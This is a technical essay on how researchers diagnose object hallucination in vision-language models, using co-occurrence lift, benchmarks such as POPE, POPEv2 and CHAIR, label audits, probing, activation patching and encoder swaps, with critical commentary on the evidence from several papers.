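A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" almost every time, and LLaVA did so for at least 95% of the questions in every set. Such a model constantly reports absent objects because it tends to answer "yes", regardless of which objects appear together in its training data.

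The false-alarm rate is more useful to an investigator. It measures how often the model answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". The table gives this rate for four of the 17 open models tested in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025).

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
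| PaliGemma-3B | 0.7% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

All four models wrongly report popular objects more often than random ones, and objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture more often still. *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the precision of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, falls in the same order, from 88.83% for random objects to 82.47% for popular ones and 76.11% for those that usually appear together. We would expect this if co-occurrence caused the errors, but POPE does not measure how strongly any two objects are associated, so the investigator has to count how often they appear together.

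### The calculation step by step

Call the object in the picture A and its suspected companion B.

1. For each image, list the kinds of object it contains, counting each kind once.
2. For each pair of objects, count the images that contain both. The counts form a table with one row and one column per object.
3. Divide the number of images with both A and B by the number with A. This gives *P*(B | A), how often B appears given A.
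4. Divide the result by *P*(B), the share of all images that contain B. The quotient, known as lift, is 1 if the two objects are unrelated and higher if they tend to appear together.
5. Take images with A but without B that the model did not train on, and measure how often it reports B. Do the same for images that contain neither object.

Step 5 needs the second group because a model may report B whether or not A is present. Only a higher error rate in the pictures with A than in the second group suggests that A triggers the error.

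*[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication study, found that of 82,783 COCO training images, 2,180 contain both skis and a person and 29 contain skis but no person. A person therefore appears in 98.7% of the images with skis. The original study, *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), gives 2,209 images with both, but that is probably the number of all images with skis, since 2,180 + 29 = 2,209.

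The remaining figures in this example are invented. If half of all images contain a person, the lift is 98.7% ÷ 50%, or about 2. Lift can't exceed 1 ÷ *P*(B), which is also 2 here, so the value is low even though a person is almost always present when the other object is. Rare objects can have much higher lift. If computer mice appeared in 2% of all images and in half of those with a keyboard, the lift would be 25.

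Lift is also the same in both directions, unlike *P*(B | A). Under the same assumption, only about 5% of the images with a person contain skis. Skis therefore predict a person much better than a person predicts skis, so an investigator should look at both numbers.

For step 5, COCO's evaluation set of 40,504 images would contain about 14 pictures of skis without a person, if they are as rare there as in the training set. If a model reported a person in five of them, the rate would be 36%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 61% because there are so few pictures. A rate of 2% in pictures with neither skis nor people would be clearly lower, but a rate of 20% would not. The stronger the association, the fewer natural pictures there are to test it on, so some researchers make their own by masking objects in photographs. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this to obtain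 training images that induce hallucinations. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2026) does it with models' own training images to build the benchmark POPEv2.

Lift is also unreliable for rare pairs, since one chance image can change it greatly. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013) uses the logarithm of lift (pointwise mutual information) for words on web pages and discards every pair that appears fewer than a million times. Even bizarre pairs turn up many times in a sample of a few billion documents.

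Some published tables cannot be used as estimates of *P*(B | A). For example, the COCO table in *Seeing without Looking* (2019) gives the average number of B objects in images that contain A. An average of 2 could mean two chairs in every one of those images or ten chairs in every fifth one.

### Dining tables without people, cups or bottles

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, ran a test like step 5. They selected pictures that contain a dining table but lack things that often appear with one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. The model often reported the missing objects. Correcting its internal representation of the image reduced the rate of these hallucinations by more than 50% on average. The paper charts the rates for individual objects but does not state their values.

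The correction starts from captions in the pretraining data. The researchers turn the words into vectors (lists of numbers) and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors vary most. They then remove from each image vector whatever lies along the top few directions:

*v*′ = *v* − Σ [(*v* − *m*) · *k*ᵢ] *k*ᵢ

Here *v* is the image vector, *m* is the average of the text vectors, and *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the directions to remove. The method can be applied to a finished model without any retraining. Its effect on general benchmarks was smaller than on the dining tables:

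| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before | After | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRs (lower is better) | 35.24% | 29.80% | 52.80% | 45.60% |
| CHAIRi (lower is better) | 10.40% | 8.20% | 15.80% | 12.99% |
| Share of real objects mentioned | 67.10% | 67.48% | 77.90% | 75.11% |
| POPE score (higher is better) | 87.3 | 88.4 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, so some of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. Qwen mentioned slightly more of the objects present, so this explanation does not apply to it.

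Saini and colleagues changed only the image vectors, so the directions they removed must contribute to the hallucinations. They interpret these directions as a statistical bias from language that hides visual detail. In support, they found that a linear probe identified the objects in a picture more accurately after the correction.

The experiment does not show whether the model learned the bias from pictures or captions of people at tables, because the researchers did not change the training data or compare the hallucination rates with counts from it. The top directions were also nearly the same for every text dataset they tried, and seem to relate more to grammar than to furniture. Before the correction, the vectors for parts of an image often most closely matched words such as "a" and "in" or punctuation marks, and afterwards they matched words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

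The correction may therefore work by making the visual evidence clearer without changing the model's expectations. In the earlier illustration, this would be like replacing the blurred photograph with a sharper one while the prior odds stay at 9 to 1. Repeating the test with objects that rarely appear near tables would help check this. If the correction reduced hallucinations of those objects by a similar proportion, it would not be specific to co-occurrence.

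This kind of bias also occurs without a language model. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* tested image classifiers, which only assign labels, on the 20 kinds of object in its data that depended most on a companion. One classifier's average precision for these objects was 64.3% when the companion was present and 19.1% when it was absent. Part of this gap is expected, because average precision tends to be lower for rarer cases and these objects seldom appear without their companions.

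### Objects that the labels miss

Both the co-occurrence counts and the hallucination rate depend on knowing what is in each image. If annotators overlooked a cup on a table, the cup-table pair is undercounted, and a model that correctly reports the cup appears to hallucinate. Such errors can look like hallucinations caused by co-occurrence, because an object the annotators missed is more likely to be one that usually appears with the labelled objects than a random one.

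Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had annotators relabel COCO's 5,000 validation images (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). In a sample of 600 images, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%. *unMORE* (2025) describes another attempt to label everything in the same 5,000 images, with very different results.

| Object | Original labels | Net change in Penquitt and colleagues | Added in *unMORE* |
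|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1,791 | +1,101 | 34 |
| Dining table | 697 | +92 | 2 |
| Cup | 899 | −163 | 44 |
| Bottle | 1,025 | +98 | 175 |
| Book | 1,161 | +2,057 | 18 |

The two efforts evidently followed different rules about what to label. Penquitt and colleagues counted each book on a shelf, where the original annotators had often marked only a few or drawn one box around them all. They also dropped objects when most annotators did not agree on the label, which can lower a count. Because these are counts of objects, they overstate the effect on a table of images. Finding 20 more books on a shelf changes nothing in step 1 if the original labels already included a book in that image.

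Neuhaus and Hein rechecked POPE's 500 images to measure the effect. The object was visible for 0.3% of the questions labelled "no" in the random set, 2.6% in the popular set and 2.2% in the adversarial set. Annotators had missed, for instance, people behind glass and chairs behind a tennis player. As expected, the errors were concentrated in the popular and adversarial sets, which are meant to reveal co-occurrence.

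The "yes" answers were worse, with 9.3% wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Models often gave the same wrong answers, which POPE counted as correct.

After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, InternVL2.5-26B's false-alarm rate rose from 4.0% to 6.9% on the random set and fell from 19.7% to 17.6% on the popular and adversarial sets combined. The gap between the two rates shrank from 15.7 to 10.7 percentage points, so about a third of it had come from the labels, but it is still large. Rankings by average F1 changed more. InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

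### What captions leave out

An investigator without object labels may count words in captions instead. But people who describe a photograph do not list everything in it. A caption about a birthday cake may omit the table under the cake, so word counts will underestimate how often cakes and tables appear together in images.

Labels, by contrast, are too narrow. COCO has a category for dining tables but none for coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "table". If a model mentions a coffee table, the labels alone would mark it as an error even when the captions mention the table too. CHAIR combines labels and captions because Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either alone inflated hallucination rates. CHAIR would still count a real coffee table as a hallucinated dining table if none of the human captions mentioned it. This may explain some of the dining tables at the top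 of their list, though they did not measure how many.

Whether to count objects in the captions or in the images also depends on the suspected cause of the hallucination. A model learns to write captions from captions, so counting the objects they mention may predict what it writes better than counting every object in the images. If the suspected cause is how the model recognises objects, the image counts are the better guide.

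### Common objects that look like companions

An object that is in most pictures will often appear with any other object. In *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022), a dataset of photographs taken by people with visual impairments, seven of the ten most frequent pairs include a person, such as person and rug, person and sock, and person and cup. The raw counts do not show whether people are more common in pictures with rugs than in other pictures, so step 4 divides the counts by overall frequency.

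Li and colleagues did not make this division when they compared hallucinations with COCO counts. They calculated a "hit ratio", the average share of an image's hallucinated objects that are among the *k* most frequent objects. For the ten most frequent objects in COCO, the ratio was between 42% and 55% across four models. In images containing a dining table, the ratio for the ten objects that most often appear with one was between 56% and 66%.

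Ten objects chosen at random from the 80 would make up about 12.5% of the hallucinations if all objects were equally likely, so both ratios are high. But common objects are more likely to appear on both lists, so the second ratio would be well above 12.5% even if the table had no influence on the model. The difference between the two ratios, 10 to 16 percentage points, better indicates the table's effect, but only roughly, because the ratios come from different sets of pictures.

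POPE's adversarial set has the same weakness because it also ranks co-occurring objects by raw counts. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 77.83% on the random set to 68.30% on the popular set and 66.60% on the adversarial set, so most of its decline came with the move from random to popular objects. InstructBLIP scored 88.73%, 81.37% and 74.37% on the same sets, and about half of its decline came with the move from popular to co-occurring objects.

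### Training and testing on the same source

Li and colleagues report that most of the instruction data for the models they tested came from COCO, which also supplies the pictures for CHAIR and POPE. This overlap can make a model look better than it is. If people sit at most tables in both the training and the test pictures, a model that adds a person to its description of a table by default will usually be right.

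COCO's co-occurrences also partly reflect how its makers found the pictures. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), they searched for pairs of objects, and for objects together with scenes, to get photographs containing more than one object. Photographs in *VizWiz-FewShot* average 2.29 co-occurrences each, compared with 8.87 in COCO. Expectations learned from COCO about which objects appear together may be wrong much more often on photographs like those in VizWiz-FewShot.

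Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by splitting COCO so that no pair of objects in the test captions had appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucination rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 21.3% for another. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% for a third, Neural Baby Talk, but that model relied on a separate object detector that had already trained on images from the new test set, so its score reflects the overlap that the new split was meant to remove.

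Even a perfect count of which objects appear together in COCO covers only part of a vision-language model's training data. The model's vision encoder and language model were usually trained earlier on other images and text, where the same objects may appear together more or less often.

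## Test the data explanation against the vision encoder and the architecture

Even if a model's errors follow the frequencies in its data, the way it processes images may be causing them. Any part of the model could be responsible, and each explanation has its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misses what is in the image | Train a probe on the encoder's output, or replace the encoder | The probe fails, or a better encoder removes the errors |
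| The connector loses it | Train probes on the features before and after the connector | Accuracy drops after the connector |
| The language model ignores it | Compare a probe on the model's internal states with its answers | The probe is right where the answer is wrong |
| Skewed data taught a default answer | Change the proportions in the data and retrain the same architecture | The errors change with the proportions |

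More than one of these explanations can be true. A fault in the encoder doesn't rule out the data explanation, because skewed data may have caused the fault. The image classifiers in the previous section contain no language model, yet they recognised objects less well without the objects that usually appear with them. The alternative to the data explanation is a limit that rebalancing the data would not remove, such as a resolution too low to show the object.

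Several research groups run these tests side by side. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) compares a model's answers with probes on the output of its encoder, connector and language model. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the encoders of two recent open model families, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, using probes that try to detect the layout of a grid.

### POPEv2: cover an object and ask about it

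The benchmark POPEv2, from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tests whether a model detects that an object is missing. The researchers took 500 random images from COCO's training set, a common source of training data for vision-language models. In each image, they chose an object that filled 5–25% of the image and covered it with a black rectangle. Annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. The models then answered the same question, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", about the original and the masked image.

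| Model | Correct "yes" on originals | Correct "no" on masked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95.4% of the original pictures and still reported the covered object in 51% of the masked ones. The drop shows that its answers depended partly on the pictures.

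Models that adapt their resolution to the image did better than LLaVA-1.5, which suggests that part of the problem is perception. But resolution cannot explain the differences within the Qwen2-VL family, because all three versions adapt it, yet the largest was much worse than the smallest at detecting that the object was missing. The smallest was somewhat more likely to answer "no" in general, as its lower score on the original pictures shows, but it scored only 6 points lower on those and 30 points higher on the masked ones.

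A black rectangle is unusual, so a model may respond differently to ordinary photographs. The rest of the picture also contains clues to what the rectangle covers. A person who saw a black rectangle at the end of a dog's lead might reasonably guess that it covered a dog, but POPEv2 would count "yes" as wrong. CounterCount largely avoids this problem because its edited pictures look natural.

The researchers attribute the errors to a bias from training. To check this, they built a second set in the same way from COCO's validation images, which they treat as new to LLaVA-1.5, and the model's F1 score was higher on that set. The model may have remembered some of the training pictures. Remembering that a particular picture contained a dog is a different fault from learning that dogs usually appear in such scenes, and it can happen even when the data are perfectly balanced. The comparison also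 covers only one model, and the two sets contain different pictures.

### Does the fault lie in the output head?

To locate the bias, the researchers trained linear probes on the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 7,000 ordinary COCO images, half of them with a dog, and tested the probes on 177 images in which they had masked the dog. In the language model, probes on the image features were 100% accurate in the early layers and 94.92% accurate in the last. The model answered correctly for 80.79% of the images. The researchers concluded that the bias lies mainly in the output head, which failed to turn accurate internal information into correct answers.

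The gap between the probes and the answers is real, but I don't think it supports that conclusion, for several reasons.

None of the 177 test images shows a dog, so a probe that always predicted "no dog" would score 100%. The probes can presumably detect dogs in ordinary photographs, because they were trained on a balanced set. But they may also predict "no dog" whenever a large black rectangle appears. Pictures with a visible dog and a black rectangle elsewhere would test this.

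Dogs also seem to be an easy case. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly for 80.79% of the masked dogs but only 49.0% of all masked objects in POPEv2. The probes might do worse on the objects that cause most of the errors.

A probe can detect information that the model itself cannot use. The probe learned its one task from thousands of labelled examples, and it averages the internal states over many input positions, whereas the output head receives only the state at the last position. The information may be present at the image positions but never reach the last one, in which case the fault would be in the layers that should have moved it there.

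The head's own arithmetic also limits what it can do. Leaving aside any constant terms, its preference for "yes" over "no" is:

score("yes") − score("no") = (*w*yes − *w*no) · *h*

Here *h* is the state at the last position, and *w*yes and *w*no are the head's weights for the two words. These weights are the same whether the question is about a dog or a toaster. The head can therefore make "yes" more likely in general, but the earlier layers have to compute whether this particular object is present and encode the result in *h*.

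The head can contribute more to hallucination when the model writes a caption, because each object's name has its own weights. In a picture with a remote control, the researchers found that "TV" and "laptop" received higher scores than other absent objects. This fits a co-occurrence learned in training, but the scores depend on both *h* and the head, so they do not show which of the two holds the association. Obliviate, the researchers' repair, reduces the errors by retraining only the head. This doesn't show that the fault is in the head, because a change at the last step can compensate for a fault in an earlier one.

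### Evidence from the earlier layers

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that contribute to hallucinations. They tested five models of different designs with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a picture and a question, and store the output of every component.
2. Run it again with enough noise added to the image features to reduce its accuracy to chance.
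3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component's stored output.
4. Measure how far this moves the model's preference between "yes" and "no".

They then used 1,000 POPE questions about absent objects to compare the results when the model answered correctly with those when it hallucinated. Components that mattered more during hallucinations were concentrated in the early layers and at both ends of the network, while those that mattered more for correct answers were mostly in the middle and later layers.

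Weakening the first kind of component reduced hallucinations by 40% (LLaVA-v1.6) to 76% (Llama-3.2-Vision) on 400 separate questions, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Weakening the same number of random components gave no consistent reduction. The layers before the head therefore contribute to the errors. The method did not test the head, so its share is unknown.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this organisation comes from training and not from any particular architecture, because it appeared in all five models. But the models also share much of their architecture, since they all pass image features to a transformer that predicts the next token. To separate the effects of training and architecture, the researchers would have to vary the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

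Other probing studies disagree about what happens to visual information when it reaches the language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could read the positions of points in a chart with 100% accuracy from the encoders of three models, but less accurately from their language models. In Llama-3.2, accuracy rose through the language model's layers but never reached the encoder's level, which suggests that information is lost between the encoder and the language model. By contrast, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, on tasks such as outlining objects, the best image features inside the language model outperformed those it received from the connector.

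Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of information. A language model may represent more clearly which object is where while losing the exact coordinates. An investigator should therefore probe for the specific detail that the model gets wrong, because a result for dogs may not apply to clock hands.

### When the picture changes but the answer does not

If a language model ignores visual evidence, changing the evidence should leave its answer unchanged. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer to a classic visual illusion after an edit that reverses the correct answer. This result is compatible with all the possible causes the paper lists, which include tangled visual features, low resolution, strong expectations from language and a lack of counterfactual examples in training.

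In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tried to narrow this down by blurring the part of each picture that the question was about. Zhang selected 83 cases in which the blur hardly changed the output of one model, Qwen3-VL. For each of six models, a probe on the encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But the models' preferred answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder encodes the change and the language model often fails to use it.

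This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study chose cases where one model's output barely moved, which guaranteed a small change in that model's answers. The probes also detected blur rather than objects. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, and if the picture contains no dog, "no" is the right answer however blurred it is. On POPE, Qwen3-VL answered 10.5% of questions wrongly in the fifth where blurring affected the model least, and none wrongly in the fifth where blurring affected it most. Errors were therefore more common where blurring had little effect, but about nine in ten of those answers were correct. On another visual benchmark, MMVP, the pattern was reversed, with an error rate of 15.0% where blurring affected the model least and 25.0% where it affected the model most.

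The six models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang takes this as a sign that the models' similar pretraining determines which pictures they ignore. That would favour the data explanation, but badly placed blurs are a simpler possible cause. The same software chose the area to blur for every model, so a bad placement would have made all of them look insensitive on that question.

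### Testing the parts one at a time

In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the three main parts of LLaVA separately. To test the language model, they replaced each picture with a written list of the objects in it. To test the vision encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, they had it choose which of two sentences matched the picture, when one sentence named an object in the picture and the other named an absent object. The table gives accuracy on the three POPE sets.

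| What they tested | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model (LLaVA-13B), with pictures | 91.33% | 88.33% | 84.33% |
| Its language model, with lists of objects | 99.67% | 99.67% | 99.33% |
| CLIP alone | 83.33% | 87.30% | 86.00% |

The language model made almost no errors when it had a list, even on the adversarial set, where the absent objects are ones that usually appear with those present. Jing and colleagues conclude that the main cause of hallucination is the encoder or the connector. However, a list is much clearer than a photograph, and checking whether it contains a word is easy. The result shows that explicit evidence overrides the language model's expectations, but not that those expectations are harmless when the evidence is uncertain, as in the earlier example of the slightly unclear photograph.

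The differences between the POPE sets suggest the opposite. The whole model's accuracy fell by 7 points from the random to the adversarial set, as we would expect if co-occurrence caused some of its errors. CLIP's accuracy rose by almost 3 points. The bias towards objects that often appear together may therefore arise after the encoder. This evidence is only suggestive, because CLIP chose between two sentences while the whole model answered yes or no, and a model can choose the right sentence even if it would have accepted both.

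Jing and colleagues trained probes to classify images from features taken before and after the connector. Accuracy fell from 96.27% to 96.15% on a ten-class dataset and from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The connector evidently keeps most of the information needed to identify an image's main subject. The test does not cover small background objects, which are more relevant to hallucination.

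They also found that the converted image features barely resembled the features of matching captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). They regard this as a possible cause of hallucination. It may not be one, because a language model can learn to read image features that look nothing like words, and their own attempt to fix the mismatch had little effect. Training the connector to bring the two sets of features closer raised LLaVA-7B's accuracy from 87.42% to 88.56% on the random set but lowered it from 85.13% to 84.57% on the adversarial one. Training CLIP on more detailed captions raised the same scores to 87.80% and 85.87%.

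### Replacing the encoder

Changing part of a model provides stronger evidence than probing it. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers blame language too readily for hallucinations and overlook errors in vision. They changed the input image or the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the model's average accuracy on the three POPE sets.

| Change | Accuracy |
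|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.739 |
| Image reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 0.751 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 0.822 |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 0.864 |

Accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the visual input, so better input does reduce the model's errors. The stronger encoder cut the error rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, eliminating about one error in seven. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to POPE's labels, many of which Neuhaus and Hein found to be wrong, but most of the model's mistakes remained with the stronger encoder.

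The results with noise and small images also do not count against skewed data. If the model gives its default answer when the evidence is weak, a worse picture should produce more default answers. The reported average combines the random and adversarial sets, so it does not show which objects the extra errors involved. If they mainly involved objects that usually appear with those in the picture, the model would be falling back on what it had learned about co-occurrence. If they were equally common for random objects, poor vision would be enough to explain them.

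Swapping the encoder also changes the encoder's training data. Google trained SigLIP on a different collection of images and captions from the one OpenAI used for CLIP, and with a different training objective. The gain could come from a better design, more or better-balanced data, or both. The language model also needs more retraining to use the new encoder's features. The swap shows that the choice of encoder matters, but not which property is responsible.

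A weaker encoder does not always make a model much worse. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three models with CLIP encoders. When they limited how much information the features of one part of an image could take from the rest, the language model largely made up for the loss. This may be why replacing LLaVA's encoder with a weaker one lowered its score by only 2 points.

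Xu and colleagues also conclude from a fine-tuning experiment that the model's original errors were visual. They trained the model to tell normal images from versions with tiny alterations designed to make it hallucinate, which raised its POPE accuracy from 0.842 to 0.881. When they used false captions instead of altered images, accuracy reached only 0.849. But the fine-tuning changed the language model and the connector as well as the encoder, so the gain does not show which of them caused the errors. The method may also work better with altered images than with false captions.

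### Comparing finished models

*What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines which design choices are associated with fewer hallucinations. Its benchmark, CoSimUE, pairs each original picture with an edited one that reverses the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Some edits change which objects appear together. Others make small random changes to test whether the model confuses things that look alike. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures.

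| Comparison | Co-occurrence pairs | Look-alike pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, language model of 7B → 13B | 60.95% → 62.43% | 71.84% → 71.84% |
| BLIP2, smaller → larger language model | 30.91% → 32.25% | 43.28% → 31.03% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, lower → higher resolution | 33.71% → 34.91% | 44.58% → 47.70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B → LLaVA-1.6-7B | 34.91% → 60.95% | 47.70% → 71.84% |

He and colleagues conclude that better language models reduce co-occurrence errors, and that better encoders and higher resolution reduce confusion between similar objects. If so, the type of error would indicate which part to examine, but the evidence is thin. The published percentages imply 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 look-alike pairs. On those counts, the larger language model in LLaVA-1.6 got five more co-occurrence pairs right, and the higher resolution in LLaVA-1.5 got about four more co-occurrence pairs and five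 more look-alike pairs right. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The gain from LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6 was far too large to be due to chance. But LLaVA-1.6 combined higher resolution with better instruction data, so the comparison cannot show whether the architecture or the data caused the gain. POPEv2 has the same problem, since its LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6.

Comparisons between different companies' models are even harder to interpret. GLM-4.5 got 85.35% of all pairs right, GPT-5 72.66% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.16%. He et al. link GLM-4.5's result to its deep, narrow network and its module for locating objects. They argue that their test reflects architecture because no model received extra training for it. But the models had already learned from different data, and testing them without further training doesn't remove that difference.

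### Why average attention is misleading

Some researchers measure how much of a model's attention goes to the image to try to show that the model does not use it. If the model attended less to the image when naming hallucinated objects than when naming real ones, this would suggest that the hallucinations came from the language model's priors.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) examined captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 COCO images. On average, the model's attention to the image was higher when it named a real object than when it named a hallucinated one. But attention to the image also falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late in the caption. Among objects at the same position, attention to the image was often as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones, or higher.

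This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the total reverses within each group. Here is how it works with invented numbers for 100 real and 100 hallucinated objects:

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 80 objects, 30% attention | 20 objects, 10% attention | 26% |
| Hallucinated objects | 20 objects, 32% attention | 80 objects, 12% attention | 16% |

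The hallucinated objects receive slightly more attention in both parts of the caption, but their overall average is much lower because most of them appear late.

Repetition has a similar effect. A model attends more to the image when it mentions an object for the first time, and it repeats real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

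Average attention is therefore poor evidence that a model hallucinates because it ignores the image. Attention values from individual layers and attention heads (the units that compute attention) can still be informative, and Zohrabi and colleagues use them in their hallucination detector. The same caution applies to counts of co-occurring objects. If hallucinations come late in captions, where the objects mentioned tend to be small and in the background, an investigator should compare objects of similar size and position before attributing the errors to frequency.

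Changing attention is a better test than measuring it. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) amplified selected attention heads in three reasoning models and raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points. They distinguish two faults: poor perception in the early layers and drift from the evidence in the later ones. Of 200 hallucinations they inspected by hand, they attributed about 16% to poor perception, 20% to drift and 10% to both, which leaves more than half explained by neither.

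### Perception first, or data as well?

The case for improving perception first is largely practical. Nobody can list, let alone correct, every skew in a dataset of billions of images, but better perception helps against every default at once, including those no one has noticed. The experiment with lists of objects shows that the language model's expectations matter little when the evidence is explicit. Higher resolution and stronger encoders also tend to help in the comparisons above. He and colleagues conclude that visual input is still the weaker component of current models, and that improving it together with its alignment to language brings the largest gains.

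A better encoder cannot help when the picture doesn't contain the answer, for example because one object hides another. The model can then rely only on learned expectations. Poor perception also doesn't explain why most of the wrong answers on CounterCount were the usual number. The model must have learned which number is usual, and the training data is the most likely source. If the encoder also learned from skewed data, as the image classifiers did, then studying the data is part of improving perception.

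I find the case for studying both more convincing, mainly because most errors remained after the change to a stronger encoder. But none of these experiments varies the data and the encoder independently. A direct test would train four models of the same design, pairing a weaker or stronger encoder with skewed or balanced data. Both encoders would have to learn from the same images, so that swapping them did not also change the data. If default answers arise when a model has both skewed expectations and weak evidence, they should be common only in the model with the weaker encoder and skewed data. If they were just as common with balanced data, the skew would not be their cause.

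## Trace a false answer to phrases and training documents

If a model learned a false answer from its training data, an investigator can try to trace the answer back to that data. The easiest first step is to find which words in the prompt bring out the false answer, because this only requires questioning the model. The investigator can then look for those words in the training documents.

### Find the words that bring back the falsehood

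Sun and colleagues, who derived the bound on how strongly training can teach a rare phrase, also built an algorithm that traces a falsehood to part of the prompt. It searches for the phrase (again, not necessarily an unbroken one) that most reliably brings back the same falsehood when the rest of the prompt changes. The score of a phrase is:

Ψ = log [*P*(falsehood | phrase) ÷ *P*(falsehood)]

Here *P*(falsehood | phrase) is the fraction of answers to prompts containing the phrase in which the falsehood appears, and *P*(falsehood) is the fraction of all answers in which it appears. Their ratio is the same as lift for pairs of objects. If the falsehood appears in 5% of all answers and in 60% of answers to prompts with the phrase, the lift is 12 and Ψ is about 2.5.

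1. Make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar embeddings (numerical representations). "Born" might become "died" or "founded".
2. Run the model on each variant and record whether the falsehood appears.
3. Score every single token of the original prompt and keep the best 20.
4. Extend each of these by one more token from the prompt, score the results, and again keep the best 20.
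5. Repeat until the phrase reaches the chosen length.

A 30-token prompt contains about a billion possible phrases, far too many to score. A beam search that keeps 20 candidates at each step, instead of one, is less likely to drop a token that matters only in combination with others. Step 1 leaves long phrases intact less often than short ones, so their scores are based on fewer examples.

To test the algorithm, Sun and colleagues took false answers on subjects such as software packages, scientific references and biographies. For each one, they kept a phrase half as long as the prompt, surrounded it with either random tokens or text written by another language model, and measured how often the model repeated the falsehood. Llama-70B repeated it 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the next best method, which picks the tokens that receive the most attention. On OLMo-7B the figures were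 42.5% and 27.5%.

The comparison favours the new algorithm because it searches for the property that the test measures, while the older methods are designed to explain one answer to one prompt. The rates also include falsehoods that the model would have produced anyway. On numerical questions, Llama-70B repeated the falsehood 86.8% of the time with the algorithm's phrases and 58.4% of the time with phrases chosen by attention. The model may give some of those answers almost regardless of the prompt.

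In one example, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its address on the research archive arXiv. It instead described the famous paper that introduced the optimiser Adam. The algorithm traced this error to pieces of the address, including the digits that encode the date October 2014, two months before the Adam paper appeared. GPT-4o still named Adam when similar addresses with different final digits followed a jumble of words from several languages or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

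GPT-4o seems to have responded to the form of the address and the approximate date by defaulting to a well-known paper of the period. Sun and colleagues note that other famous papers from earlier years may turn up in the same way. Changing the prompt and observing the answer showed that the address triggers the error, but not how GPT-4o learned the link. OpenAI has not published the training data that could settle this.

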